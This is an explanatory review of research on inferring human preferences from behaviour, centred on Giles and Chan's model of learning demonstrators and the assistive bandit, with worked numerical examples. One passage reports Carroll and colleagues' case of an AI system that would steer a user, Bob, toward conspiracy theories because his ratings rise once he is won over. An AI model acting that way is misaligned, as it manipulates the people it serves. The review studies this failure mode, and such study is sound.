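# Inferring Preferences from People Who Are Still Learning: The Work of Giles, Chan, Critch and Dragan

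## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and the assumption that people already know them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from what they do. A music recommender faces an everyday version of this task. Suppose a new listener plays five jazz tracks because a friend's playlist began with jazz, then plays three folk tracks and discovers that they like folk better. A recommender that treats every play as a sign of settled taste counts five against three and wrongly infers that the listener prefers jazz. It ignores the order of the plays, which is some evidence of what the listener discovered. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with films, where a user samples several genres before settling on thrillers.

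In *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences*, a paper for the HAMLETS workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Giles and Chan (2020) asked what changes when a machine observing a person allows for the fact that the person is still learning. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot that helps such a person, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how people's biases affect the inference of their preferences. Citing the 2020 paper as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2019) is a mistake that combines details from all three papers.

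### From choices to a reward function

IRL represents preferences by a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed IRL as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended it for modelling how humans and animals learn and for giving an artificial agent a goal to pursue. They also thought a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation.

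Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes no choice, and a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good. One response is to keep a probability for each candidate instead of picking a winner. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward function) × P(reward function)

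The result is the posterior. To compute it, the observer needs a model of how people choose, because the middle term is the probability that someone with those preferences would have behaved as this person did. If the model has people always taking the best option, a single lapse rules out the true reward function for good. Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, though not every time:

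P(choose a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every available option b. Chan and colleagues call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation.

Suppose the recommender considers only two candidates for the listener: a jazz lover, who values jazz at 1 and folk at 0, and a folk lover, who values them the other way round. With β = 1, a jazz lover plays jazz with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a folk lover plays it with probability 0.27. The recommender starts at even odds. One jazz play multiplies the odds on "jazz lover" by 0.73/0.27, about 2.7, which raises the posterior from 50% to 73%. Each folk play divides the odds by the same factor. The listener's five jazz plays and three folk plays therefore have the same effect as two jazz plays, which makes the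 odds about 7.4 to 1 and the posterior on "jazz lover" 88%. A higher β assumes a more consistent listener and makes the recommender surer of the wrong answer. With β = 3, the same eight plays give a posterior above 99%.

When actions have later consequences, the model replaces R(a) with the action's long-run value, which is the reward now plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. Both versions use the true value in the exponent, so they allow for slips in acting but not for mistakes about what the options are worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore warn that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning or exploration.

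### Stationarity and three ways it fails

A stationary demonstrator is a person whose rule for choosing stays the same for as long as the machine observes them. If the listener were stationary, they would be as likely to play jazz at the eighth track as at the first, and the order of the eight plays would not affect the posterior.

People depart from this for different reasons. The listener is learning what they like: they would always have enjoyed folk more, and only their estimate of it has changed. Someone else may know what they like but still be learning how the world works. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, discuss a diner who may not know that a noodle shop has closed. Such a diner walks to the shop, finds it closed and eats elsewhere from then on, but still likes noodles as much as before. Preferences can also change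 outright. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

Giles and Chan let the demonstrator learn about the environment or the task while the reward function stays fixed, so their analysis applies to the listener and the diner but not to Alice. The literature does not always distinguish these cases. In the introduction to the bandit paper, Chan and colleagues move from preferences that "change with experience and time" to people learning about their preferences as if they were the same thing, although in their model they fix the rewards before the first choice.

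An acquired taste shows how hard it can be to distinguish learning a preference from changing one. Someone finds free jazz unpleasant at first and loves it by the thirtieth record. People who call this an acquired taste usually mean that the early records really were unpleasant and the same music became more rewarding, which on the plain reading is a change of preference. If it were learning in Giles and Chan's sense, the music would have been just as rewarding all along, and the listener would have misjudged it, perhaps because the first record was a poor one.

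A modeller can avoid that conclusion by describing the outcomes in more detail. If the reward function gives one value to free jazz heard with an untrained ear and another to free jazz heard with a trained ear, it never has to change. Exposure changes the listener's situation, and the listener discovers where exposure leads, so the listener is learning how the world works. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, and a log of plays will probably fit both.

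The choice between them matters once a machine acts on what it has inferred. If the listener has been learning, their later choices deserve more weight because they rest on better information about the same thing. If the listener has changed, favouring their later choices needs a separate argument. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the exposure at −100 at first, and at +100 once it has won him over. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will choose to influence him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Listening to thirty records of free jazz follows much the same pattern, with an unpleasant start and then a long run of enjoyment, but most people would call that a musical education and what happened to Bob manipulation.

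Carroll and colleagues grant in general terms that attaching a different story to the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Their formalism also does not single out learners, since the changing "cognitive state" covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should optimise when preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people would not want or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. Giles and Chan set this problem aside by holding the reward function fixed, which is a real restriction for acquired tastes.

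### What earlier work assumed about the person

Russell proposed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), two years before his paper with Ng. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that, by convention, the observed person is called the "expert" and the machine the "learner". Russell later founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers in and around that group gradually relaxed the assumption that the observed person is an expert.

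Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that people act as if unobserved. They set up a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. They found that expert behaviour is generally a poor way to teach the robot. In their grid example, an expert walks to one high-reward spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the maximum is. A human who is trying to teach visits both high-reward spots, which gives up some reward but leaves the robot with a better estimate. The human in this game is more helpful than the one in classical IRL but just as well informed, because the human is told the reward function before the first move.

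Outside Berkeley, Evans and colleagues dropped the assumption that people are well-informed and consistent. Their starting example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from optimality as random noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. Evans and colleagues propose inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together. The main bias they consider is hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever is close at hand. In one of their examples, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Counting visits would suggest that the person prefers donuts, but their model, which allows for temptation on the way to the café, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That is only a modest lean, which is appropriate for three observations. Evans and colleagues also asked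 120 people to explain comparable paths, after showing them evidence that the walker liked the café. These judges reasoned in a similar way, giving the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues list this work among those that assume a fixed human policy. That is a little unfair, because the simulated people in Evans and colleagues' model revise their beliefs about the world when they observe something new. Their framework fits the diner at the locked door but not the listener, since it assumes that people know their own utility function from the start.

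An observer who allows that people may be biased must use their behaviour to infer both their reward function and the "planner" that turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. For example, a listener who always plays folk may love it and choose well, hate it and reliably choose what they like least, or care about nothing and play folk by rote. All three explanations predict every play perfectly, and watching the listener in more situations need not help.

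Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, the absurd accounts are among the simplest, and the account that reverses both the preferences and the competence is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how well they pursue it that no amount of observation can supply.

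Watching a person learn does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their setting can represent behaviour that depends on the past by including the whole history in the current situation. A listener who drifts from jazz to folk is therefore as open to perverse explanations as one who never drifts, and an observer has to assume something about how people learn.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far data could replace such assumptions. They simulated demonstrators with various biases in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. In one version, the network was trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then used to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. Acting on the inferred rewards achieved on average 89.5% of the maximum reward, compared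 with 79.7% when assuming Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and 67.0% when assuming optimal ones. But the network planned imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact model of the planning achieved 98.1% and the learned model 86.9%. Shah and colleagues judged this loss larger than the gain from learning the biases.

Another version had no known rewards and began from a network trained to plan optimally. Without that starting point, its average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. This is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem when nothing is assumed about the planner's competence. Every version also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, which is a form of stationarity.

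By 2019, researchers had allowed for noise, teaching, false beliefs and unknown biases, but they still assumed that people knew their own reward function. The bandit paper of the same year dropped that assumption for a robot that steps in to help. Giles and Chan also modelled a person who is still learning, but returned to a machine that only watches.

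## How a learner's changing choices reveal preferences

When someone tries an option, sees the result and then chooses differently, their reaction is evidence of what they like. Giles and Chan built a simple model of such a person and an observer that uses the model to infer the person's preferences from their choices. In some small simulated environments, the observer learned more from the learner than from a demonstrator who knew from the start what every action was worth and did not change how they chose.

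### The learner

The person's choices are modeled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions in sequence. In each state the person picks an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to another state with some probability. One run from start to finish is called a trajectory. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ.

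The learner does not know what any action is worth. They keep a table of estimates, written Q̂(s, a), of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Every entry starts at zero. The learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule with these estimates in the exponent, and a stationary demonstrator follows the same rule with the true values. Because the learner's estimates all start at zero, their first trajectory is random and reveals nothing about their preferences. At the end of each trajectory they revise the estimate for every state and action they passed through:

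Q̂(s, a) ← N/(N + 1) × Q̂(s, a) + 1/(N + 1) × y(s, a)

The target y(s, a) is the learner's latest measure of the action's value. If N counts the earlier visits to that state and action, each estimate is the average of all the targets so far. For example, targets of 4, 2 and 0 give estimates of 4, 3 and 2.

Giles and Chan tried three ways of computing the target, which differ in how the learner treats an action that pays off only later:

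- Direct evaluation adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed: y = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) and so on to the end of the trajectory.
- Q-learning takes the immediate reward and relies on the table for the rest: y = r(t) + γ V̂(next state). Here V̂ averages the estimates in the next state, weighted by how likely the learner is to choose each action. (Textbook Q-learning uses the best next action instead.)
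- TD(λ) mixes the two: y = r(t) + γ [λ y(next step) + (1 − λ) V̂(next state)]. Setting λ to 1 gives direct evaluation, and setting it to 0 gives Q-learning.

Suppose the learner's first trajectory has two steps, with rewards of 0 and then 4, and γ is 0.98. Direct evaluation immediately credits the first step with 3.92. Q-learning credits it with 0 because the table still has zero for the state between the steps, so the reward of 4 affects the first step only on a later trajectory. With λ at 0.5, the first step is credited with 1.96.

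### Reasoning backwards from the choices

The observer sees the states and actions but never the rewards. In what Giles and Chan call Algorithm 1, it keeps one simulated learner for each candidate reward function, all starting from a table of zeros. For every trajectory it goes through four steps:

1. It turns each simulated learner's table into choice probabilities.
2. It multiplies the posterior of each candidate by the probability that the matching simulated learner would have taken the actions the person took.
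3. It fills in the rewards the person would have received on this trajectory if that candidate were true.
4. It updates each simulated learner's table with those rewards.

The third step works because the observer sees the outcomes. It does not know whether the person enjoyed the apple they were given, but it can work out what an apple lover and a banana lover would each have learned from it.

The listener who played five jazz tracks and then three folk tracks shows the effect. Giles and Chan did not study this case, so the figures only illustrate their algorithm. Each play is one trajectory, β = 1, and the reward is 1 for the genre the listener likes and 0 for the other. For a folk lover, the jazz tracks bring no reward, so the listener's estimates for both genres stay at zero and each of the first six choices has probability 0.5. The first folk track raises the estimate for folk to 1, and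 the folk lover then chooses folk with probability 0.73 each time. A jazz lover would have discovered jazz on the first track and would have chosen folk with probability only 0.27 at each of the last three plays. The eight plays are therefore three times as likely to come from a folk lover, which gives a posterior of 75%. From the same plays, the recommender that assumed a stationary listener put 88% on the jazz lover. The order of the plays now matters too, and three folk tracks followed by five jazz tracks would put 98% on the jazz lover.

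This observer needs to know the person's update rule, their β and their starting estimates. It does not need a model of the environment, because a simulated learner's table depends only on what the person has already experienced.

### Apples and bananas

Giles and Chan measure how revealing a demonstrator is by mutual information:

M = H(θ) − H(θ | trajectories)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and θ is the unknown reward function. If there are two equally likely candidates for θ, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a demonstrator who reveals which one is correct conveys one bit.

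In their two-action example, action A yields an apple and action B a banana, except that with probability ε each yields the other fruit. The person likes either apples or bananas, and the observer watches two trials. Giles and Chan plot the results as curves. The figures below come from a separate calculation using their model, assuming rewards of +1 for the liked fruit and −1 for the other, β = 1 and equal priors.

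| Probability of the other fruit (ε) | Stationary demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.38 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.06 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

The stationary demonstrator knows the odds, and one who likes apples picks A with probability 0.88 when the actions are reliable. The observer can learn a good deal from two such choices. As ε rises, the choice of action matters less to the person and their choices become more random. At ε = 0.5 both actions are equally good whichever fruit they like, so the observer learns nothing about their preference from their choices.

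The learner is equally likely to choose either action first. They then repeat that action with probability 0.73 if it yields the fruit they like, and switch with probability 0.73 if it yields the other fruit. The observer sees which fruit appeared, so ε does not affect how well it can interpret a repeat or a switch. Under these assumptions, the learner's choices become more informative about preferences than the stationary demonstrator's at an ε of about 0.32.

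At ε = 0.5 the learner is in a sense making a mistake, because they credit an action for a result that was only luck. A person who understood that the fruit was random would have no reason to repeat an action or switch. With more trials, the learner's estimates for both actions settle towards zero, and whether they repeat or switch gradually stops revealing their preferences.

### Three simulated comparisons

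Giles and Chan designed their first experiment so that a stationary demonstrator's choices would not reveal which of four reward functions it had. In an environment with four states and three actions, they chose one reward function arbitrarily and made the other three from it by reward shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Along a trajectory, almost all of these additions cancel, and the remainder shifts the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount. A Boltzmann demonstrator's choices stay the same because they depend only on the differences between those values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that even unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator cannot distinguish a reward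 function from its shaped versions.

The learner's changing choices let the observer identify the true reward function. Over 10 runs of 500 trajectories each, with a direct-evaluation learner and β = 5, the observer's posterior on that function rose to 1. With the stationary demonstrator, the posterior did not change.

This follows from the update formula. Shaping shifts the estimate of an action only after the learner has tried it, while untried actions stay at zero. If the shift in some state is +3, the first action they try there looks better than the rest and they tend to repeat it, but if it is −3, they tend to try something else. Once they have tried everything often enough, the shift cancels out because all the estimates contain it. The information therefore comes from the early period, before the estimates settle, and it depends on knowing that the learner started at zero. A learner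 with low initial expectations also tends to stay with the first thing they try, because it turns out better than they expected. In an environment without randomness, the Q-learning formula makes a shaped reward equivalent to a different set of starting estimates, so an observer who did not know the learner's initial expectations could not tell the two apart.

The second experiment used a more natural setting, a 5×5 gridworld adapted from Frozen Lake, a standard test environment. The grid has one hole and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4, which makes 25 possible reward functions. The walker slips sideways with probability ε. Giles and Chan ran the experiment 150 times and averaged over three values of ε. At β = 2 the Q-learner could be more informative than the stationary demonstrator, but at β = 10 the stationary demonstrator was more informative. More slipping reduced what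 the stationary demonstrator revealed, made little difference to the direct-evaluation learner, and seemed to increase what the Q-learner revealed. Giles and Chan suspect that noise slows the Q-learner down, leaving more changes of behaviour to observe. The direct-evaluation learner revealed most near the beginning, when few past experiences could explain a change.

The third experiment used randomly generated environments with two actions, three to six states and 16 possible reward functions, and ran 200 repetitions of 200 trajectories. A single trajectory from the Q-learner carried less information than one from the stationary demonstrator, but all the trajectories together carried more. In most cases the Q-learner's total was ahead within the first 30 trajectories. Giles and Chan explain that the stationary demonstrator repeatedly gives information about the same thing, what a near-optimal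 trajectory looks like, while the learner gives less information at a time but about many different things. Similarly, a diner who always orders their favourite dish quickly reveals the favourite but little about how they rank the rest of the menu. Raising β gave more information per trajectory but generally less in total, which fits this explanation.

The random environments, though tiny, are the best evidence that the effect also occurs in cases that weren't built to produce it. But the effect is not general, since the advantage reversed in the gridworld when the demonstrators became more consistent.

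### Whether the extra information is useful

At ε = 0.5 in the fruit example, the observer learns which fruit the person likes, but the knowledge is useless there because neither action brings more of that fruit. It becomes useful once the person can pick from a fruit bowl. Much of the learner's advantage is of this kind, so how useful it is depends on where the machine will apply what it has inferred.

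If the machine will act only in the environment where it watched the person, much of the information is useless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer often needs only to rule out reward functions that would lead to a different outcome in the application at hand, rather than identify a unique one. By that standard, the learner's success in the ambiguous environment achieves nothing, since all four reward functions lead to the same behaviour there.

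Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to mutual information as a measure in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They studied robots that choose which questions to ask a person. These robots usually pick the question expected to give the most information about the reward function's parameters, which treats all uncertainty alike, including uncertainty that never affects behaviour. When the researchers instead scored questions by how well the resulting reward functions would agree on how to rank trajectories, for example, the robots learned rewards that transferred to new domains up to 85% better.

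The gridworld shows roughly how large the problem is. Doubling both rewards doesn't change the best route, in that grid or any other, so the reward pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are interchangeable for a machine that only has to find that route. If the hole itself carries no reward, the 25 reward functions reduce to 14 that differ in more than scale. Scale alone accounts for 1.12 of the 4.64 bits of initial uncertainty, or about a quarter, and a demonstrator who reveals those bits gets full credit for them under mutual information.

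Shaped rewards, by contrast, stop being interchangeable when the environment changes. Suppose a visitor turns left in a corridor to reach a café. They may value the coffee at 1, or they may value turning left at 1 and the coffee at nothing. Leaving discounting aside, the reward for turning left is a shaped version of the reward for coffee, and turning left is the best choice under both. If the café moves to the other end of the corridor, a robot that has learned the reward for coffee will guide the visitor to the right, but a robot that has learned the reward for turning left will guide them away from the café. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show algebraically that when rewards depend on states and actions, as those of Giles and Chan do, the shaping terms cancel only under the transitions for which they were computed.

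Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise want reward functions that still produce the desired behaviour when a machine optimises them in a different environment, and they note that identifying only the best action might not be very useful in practice. The need for such reward functions is the strongest argument for learning from learners. Watching a visitor who is still learning might reveal whether they want the coffee or the left turn, which we cannot tell from fixed behaviour in a single environment.

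One other way to find out is to restrict the reward function to depend on the state alone, as Fu and colleagues do, which excludes a reward for turning left. Under certain conditions on the environment, and if the true reward is also of this form, the inferred reward remains valid under any change in the transitions. Another way is to watch an expert in more than one environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations in one fixed environment leave part of the reward function undetermined however many the observer collects, and that two sufficiently different environments can resolve it. Their method chooses the environment for each new demonstration and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

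Moving the café and watching again requires no theory of how people learn, so it is safer when someone can arrange it. An observer working from old records cannot move the café, so the learner's early choices may be the only evidence available. Giles and Chan did not test how well their inferred reward functions worked in a changed environment, so it is reasonable to expect the extra information to be useful in practice, but this has not yet been shown.

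### From simulated learners to real ones

All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated. Giles and Chan call for experiments with real people and leave open whether their model fits how humans learn. They also computed every posterior exactly, which was feasible with at most 25 reward functions. A realistic problem would need approximations, and they did not test whether the learner's advantage would remain with them.

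The most demanding assumption is that the observer knows the learning rule. Giles and Chan relaxed it in further experiments with observers who had the wrong model, but the learners in those experiments still followed one of the rules described above. Recent psychology gives reason to doubt that people do. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed 862 people choosing repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. The best classic model, a form of Q-learning with forgetting and a tendency to repeat choices, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people outside its training data. A general neural network predicted 68.3%, and guessing would get 25%. Allowing the classic model any update formula raised its score only to 60.8%. Its main error seems to be the assumption that people compress their experience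 into one running estimate per option.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found that choices in seven datasets covering 594 people were best explained by a fast, limited working memory combined with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever response the person has just made, regardless of the outcome. Algorithm 1 treats a repeated choice as a sign that the person liked the outcome, so it would wrongly infer a preference from habitual choices. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that, in a four-option task like the one Eckstein and colleagues used, people seemed to replace an option's old value with the latest reward. The learner in Giles and Chan's model instead averages all the rewards from that option. These were simple laboratory tasks with points or right-or-wrong feedback, so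 they do not settle how people learn their taste in music, but they are closer to the simulated bandits and grids than most everyday choices are.

An observer could instead learn the rule from data. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict how a person's internal estimates change with experience, using only recorded states and actions. With simulated learners, whose estimates they could check, the network's predictions of those estimates improved as it got better at predicting actions. The researchers then fitted the model to 12 people learning to steer a robot arm and used it to plan how the robot should teach 10 others. Those 10 steered closer to the optimum with the teaching than without it. But the participants were learning how the arm moved, and the researchers already knew their goal.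 An observer that knows neither the goal nor the learning rule still faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, which is that different combinations of goal and rule can explain the same behaviour.

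## What goes wrong when a learner is treated as someone who already knows

In the experiments described so far, the observer had a correct model of the demonstrator. Giles and Chan also tested observers with wrong models in the same gridworld. It has 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gives the true one a probability of 4%. In one test, the observer assumed that a Q-learner was stationary, and in the other it assumed that a stationary demonstrator was a Q-learner. Giles and Chan ran each test 150 times with β = 2. After 181 trajectories, the average posterior on the true reward function was barely above 4% in both tests.

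After 181 trajectories a posterior has usually settled on one answer, so that average probably comes from an observer who was confident of a wrong reward function in most runs and of the right one in a few, rather than one who stayed undecided. This is an inference, because Giles and Chan report only averages.

### Why the earliest behaviour misleads most

Giles and Chan also calculated what the observer would conclude from each trajectory alone. In both tests, the earliest trajectories gave the worst results.

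A Q-learner's first trajectory is random and can be up to 100 steps long, and an observer that assumes a stationary demonstrator treats every step as evidence of what the learner values. As the learner improves, its behaviour approaches what the observer expects, and individual trajectories become less misleading. But the posterior multiplies the evidence from all the trajectories, so the later ones first have to outweigh the misleading evidence from the earlier ones.

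In the opposite mismatch, the observer assumes the person is a beginner, but the person walks purposefully from the start. The observer then favours whichever reward function would make a beginner act that purposefully so early, perhaps one with larger rewards than the true one. This error also shrinks with time, because the observer expects the supposed beginner to become more competent.

Giles and Chan see these results as justifying the common approach of letting people practise before recording their demonstrations. This is sensible for an observer that can't model learning, but it leaves out the early trajectories, where a learner's changes of behaviour reveal most about their preferences. An observer with a good model of learning would do better to keep them.

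To test how accurate the observer's model of learning has to be, Giles and Chan varied λ, the setting that mixes direct evaluation with Q-learning. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a posterior of at least 20%, which is far from certain but five times the prior. Only the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as ignoring learning. However, the observer was right about everything else, including β, the starting estimates and the general form of the update rule, so the test shows only that the method can tolerate one wrong setting.

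### Good predictions can hide a wrong model

Testing observers on how well they predict a person's behaviour can favour one that is wrong about what the person wants, so it is not a reliable safeguard. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. An observer that understands the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its score below 99%.

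The same problem arises with learners. Once a learner's behavior has stabilized, an observer that assumed it was fixed from the start will predict it fairly well, even if the observer's posterior still reflects the misleading early trajectories.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model's estimate of how much she cared only returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated all her behavior as noise. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

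They also note that internet services often hold short snapshots of many people. In such data, people at different stages of the same plan can appear to have different plans. Likewise, a newcomer who plays jazz and an experienced listener who plays folk may have the same tastes. An observer can allow for learning only if it knows roughly how much experience each person has had.

### A robot that acts on what it infers

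Unlike the observer discussed so far, the robot that Chan and colleagues studied decides what the person gets to try, so its mistakes affect the person. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls that Hadfield-Menell suggested the project in 2017. They wanted to model people who learn whether they like something only by trying it, as many do with durian or cilantro.

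The model is a bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. Each round of the *assistive* bandit has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on past pulls and what they paid.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

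The two share the aim of low regret, which is the reward they lose compared with always pulling the best arm.

If the person already knows what they like and only slips now and then, the robot can simply pull the arm the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Suppose there are two arms whose average payoffs differ by 0.2, and the person suggests the better one 90% of the time. By their formula, the total expected loss is at most 0.5, or two and a half wrong pulls. Someone who has to learn the payoffs alone can't do as well, because in an ordinary bandit every strategy has some payoffs for which its regret grows at least logarithmically with time.

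Proposition 4 in their paper shows that the same robot can fail with a person who is learning. In a small example, the person knows that one option is worth 0.5. The other is new to them and pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The person is a greedy learner who suggests the new option first and then always suggests whichever option has the best average so far. The robot copies the most frequent suggestion and breaks ties in favour of the latest.

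The first try of the new option gives no reward with probability 0.3. When that happens, the person's average for the new option is 0, so they suggest the known one. Each option now has one suggestion, and the tie goes to the known option. The person suggests it again in the third round, which puts it ahead, and neither the person nor the robot ever returns to the new option. They lose 0.2 per round from then on. The loss averaged over good and bad starts stays at 0.06 per round or more, while a successful team's average loss would shrink towards zero. A robot that expected the known option every time would predict the person perfectly from the second round on.

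This greedy learner would get stuck with or without the copying robot, but the robot harms a learner who experiments. Suppose the person suggests an option at random in one round out of ten. Alone, they would retry the new option about once every 20 rounds and eventually discover that it is better. But once the known option is well ahead in the count, the robot treats every such experiment as a slip and overrules it.

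Chan and colleagues also prove that a different robot can lead the greedy learner to the better option. It sets aside certain rounds for trying each arm, and these become rarer but never stop. For the new option, they might be rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In all other rounds, the robot chooses the arm the person has suggested most often. The person sees the result of each extra try, so their average for the new option approaches 0.7. They then start suggesting it, and eventually they have suggested it more often than the known option. The robot doesn't need to see any rewards, because the person still judges the options. The proof requires only that the person suggests the arm with the best current average more often than any other arm.

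### How much the wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues then simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid either 1 or 0, with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of four such arms pays 0.8 on average, so always pulling it would earn about 40 points per game.

They simulated five kinds of learner. The ε-greedy learner chooses the best arm so far 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats an arm that has just given a reward and otherwise switches. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that the learner currently assigns to it being the best. The upper-credible-limit strategy, which researchers have used as a model of human behaviour, favours arms that might turn out to be good and adds noise. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it, and is optimal in a closely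 related game without a fixed end.

Chan and colleagues first had an observer infer the payoffs from a learner's first five choices, without helping. They measured the log-density the observer assigned to the true payoffs. This is 0 under the prior, so a negative number means the observer's estimate is worse than if it had seen nothing. They then trained a robot, a neural network with a memory, to help each kind of learner and measured how much the robot changed the total reward.

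| Learner | Log-density, right model | Log-density, assumed to know already | Change in reward, right model | Change in reward, assumed to know already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

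The observer that assumed the person already knew their preferences did worse than its prior for three of the five learners. The paper's text mentions only two of these, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, but the third, the upper-credible-limit learner, had the lowest result. Even an observer with the right model learned almost nothing from five choices by that learner or by Thompson sampling, which suggests that their early choices are mostly noise.

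When the robot acts, the ε-greedy learner suffers most from the wrong assumption that they already know their preferences, losing about a tenth of the available reward. The upper-credible-limit learner gains even when the robot makes this assumption, probably because smoothing out their noisy choices helps whatever causes the noise. The Gittins learner loses reward even when the robot uses the right model. This loss comes from imperfect training, since a perfect robot could have copied every suggestion and lost nothing.

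These results support modelling the person as a learner, but a wrong model of learning can be worse than none. Chan and colleagues tested each robot with every kind of learner, including 20 combinations in which the robot expected the wrong kind. In four of these, the learner did worse than with a robot that ignored learning. Three of the four involved a robot that expected the Gittins strategy. The Thompson sampler, for example, lost 1.53 with that robot, compared with 0.19 with the one that ignored learning. In the fourth, the upper-credible-limit learner lost 1.19 with a robot that expected win-stay-lose-shift but gained 1.28 with the one that ignored learning.

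The ε-greedy learner benefits only when the robot has exactly the right model of it. But the robot trained for ε-greedy learners helps every learner except the Gittins one, so it would be the safest default among those tested. Wrong models mattered less in the gridworld, where most wrong values of λ did little harm. This is probably because λ changes only how the learner credits delayed rewards, while the bandit strategies differ in how they explore, and a robot has to recognize when a surprising choice is an experiment.

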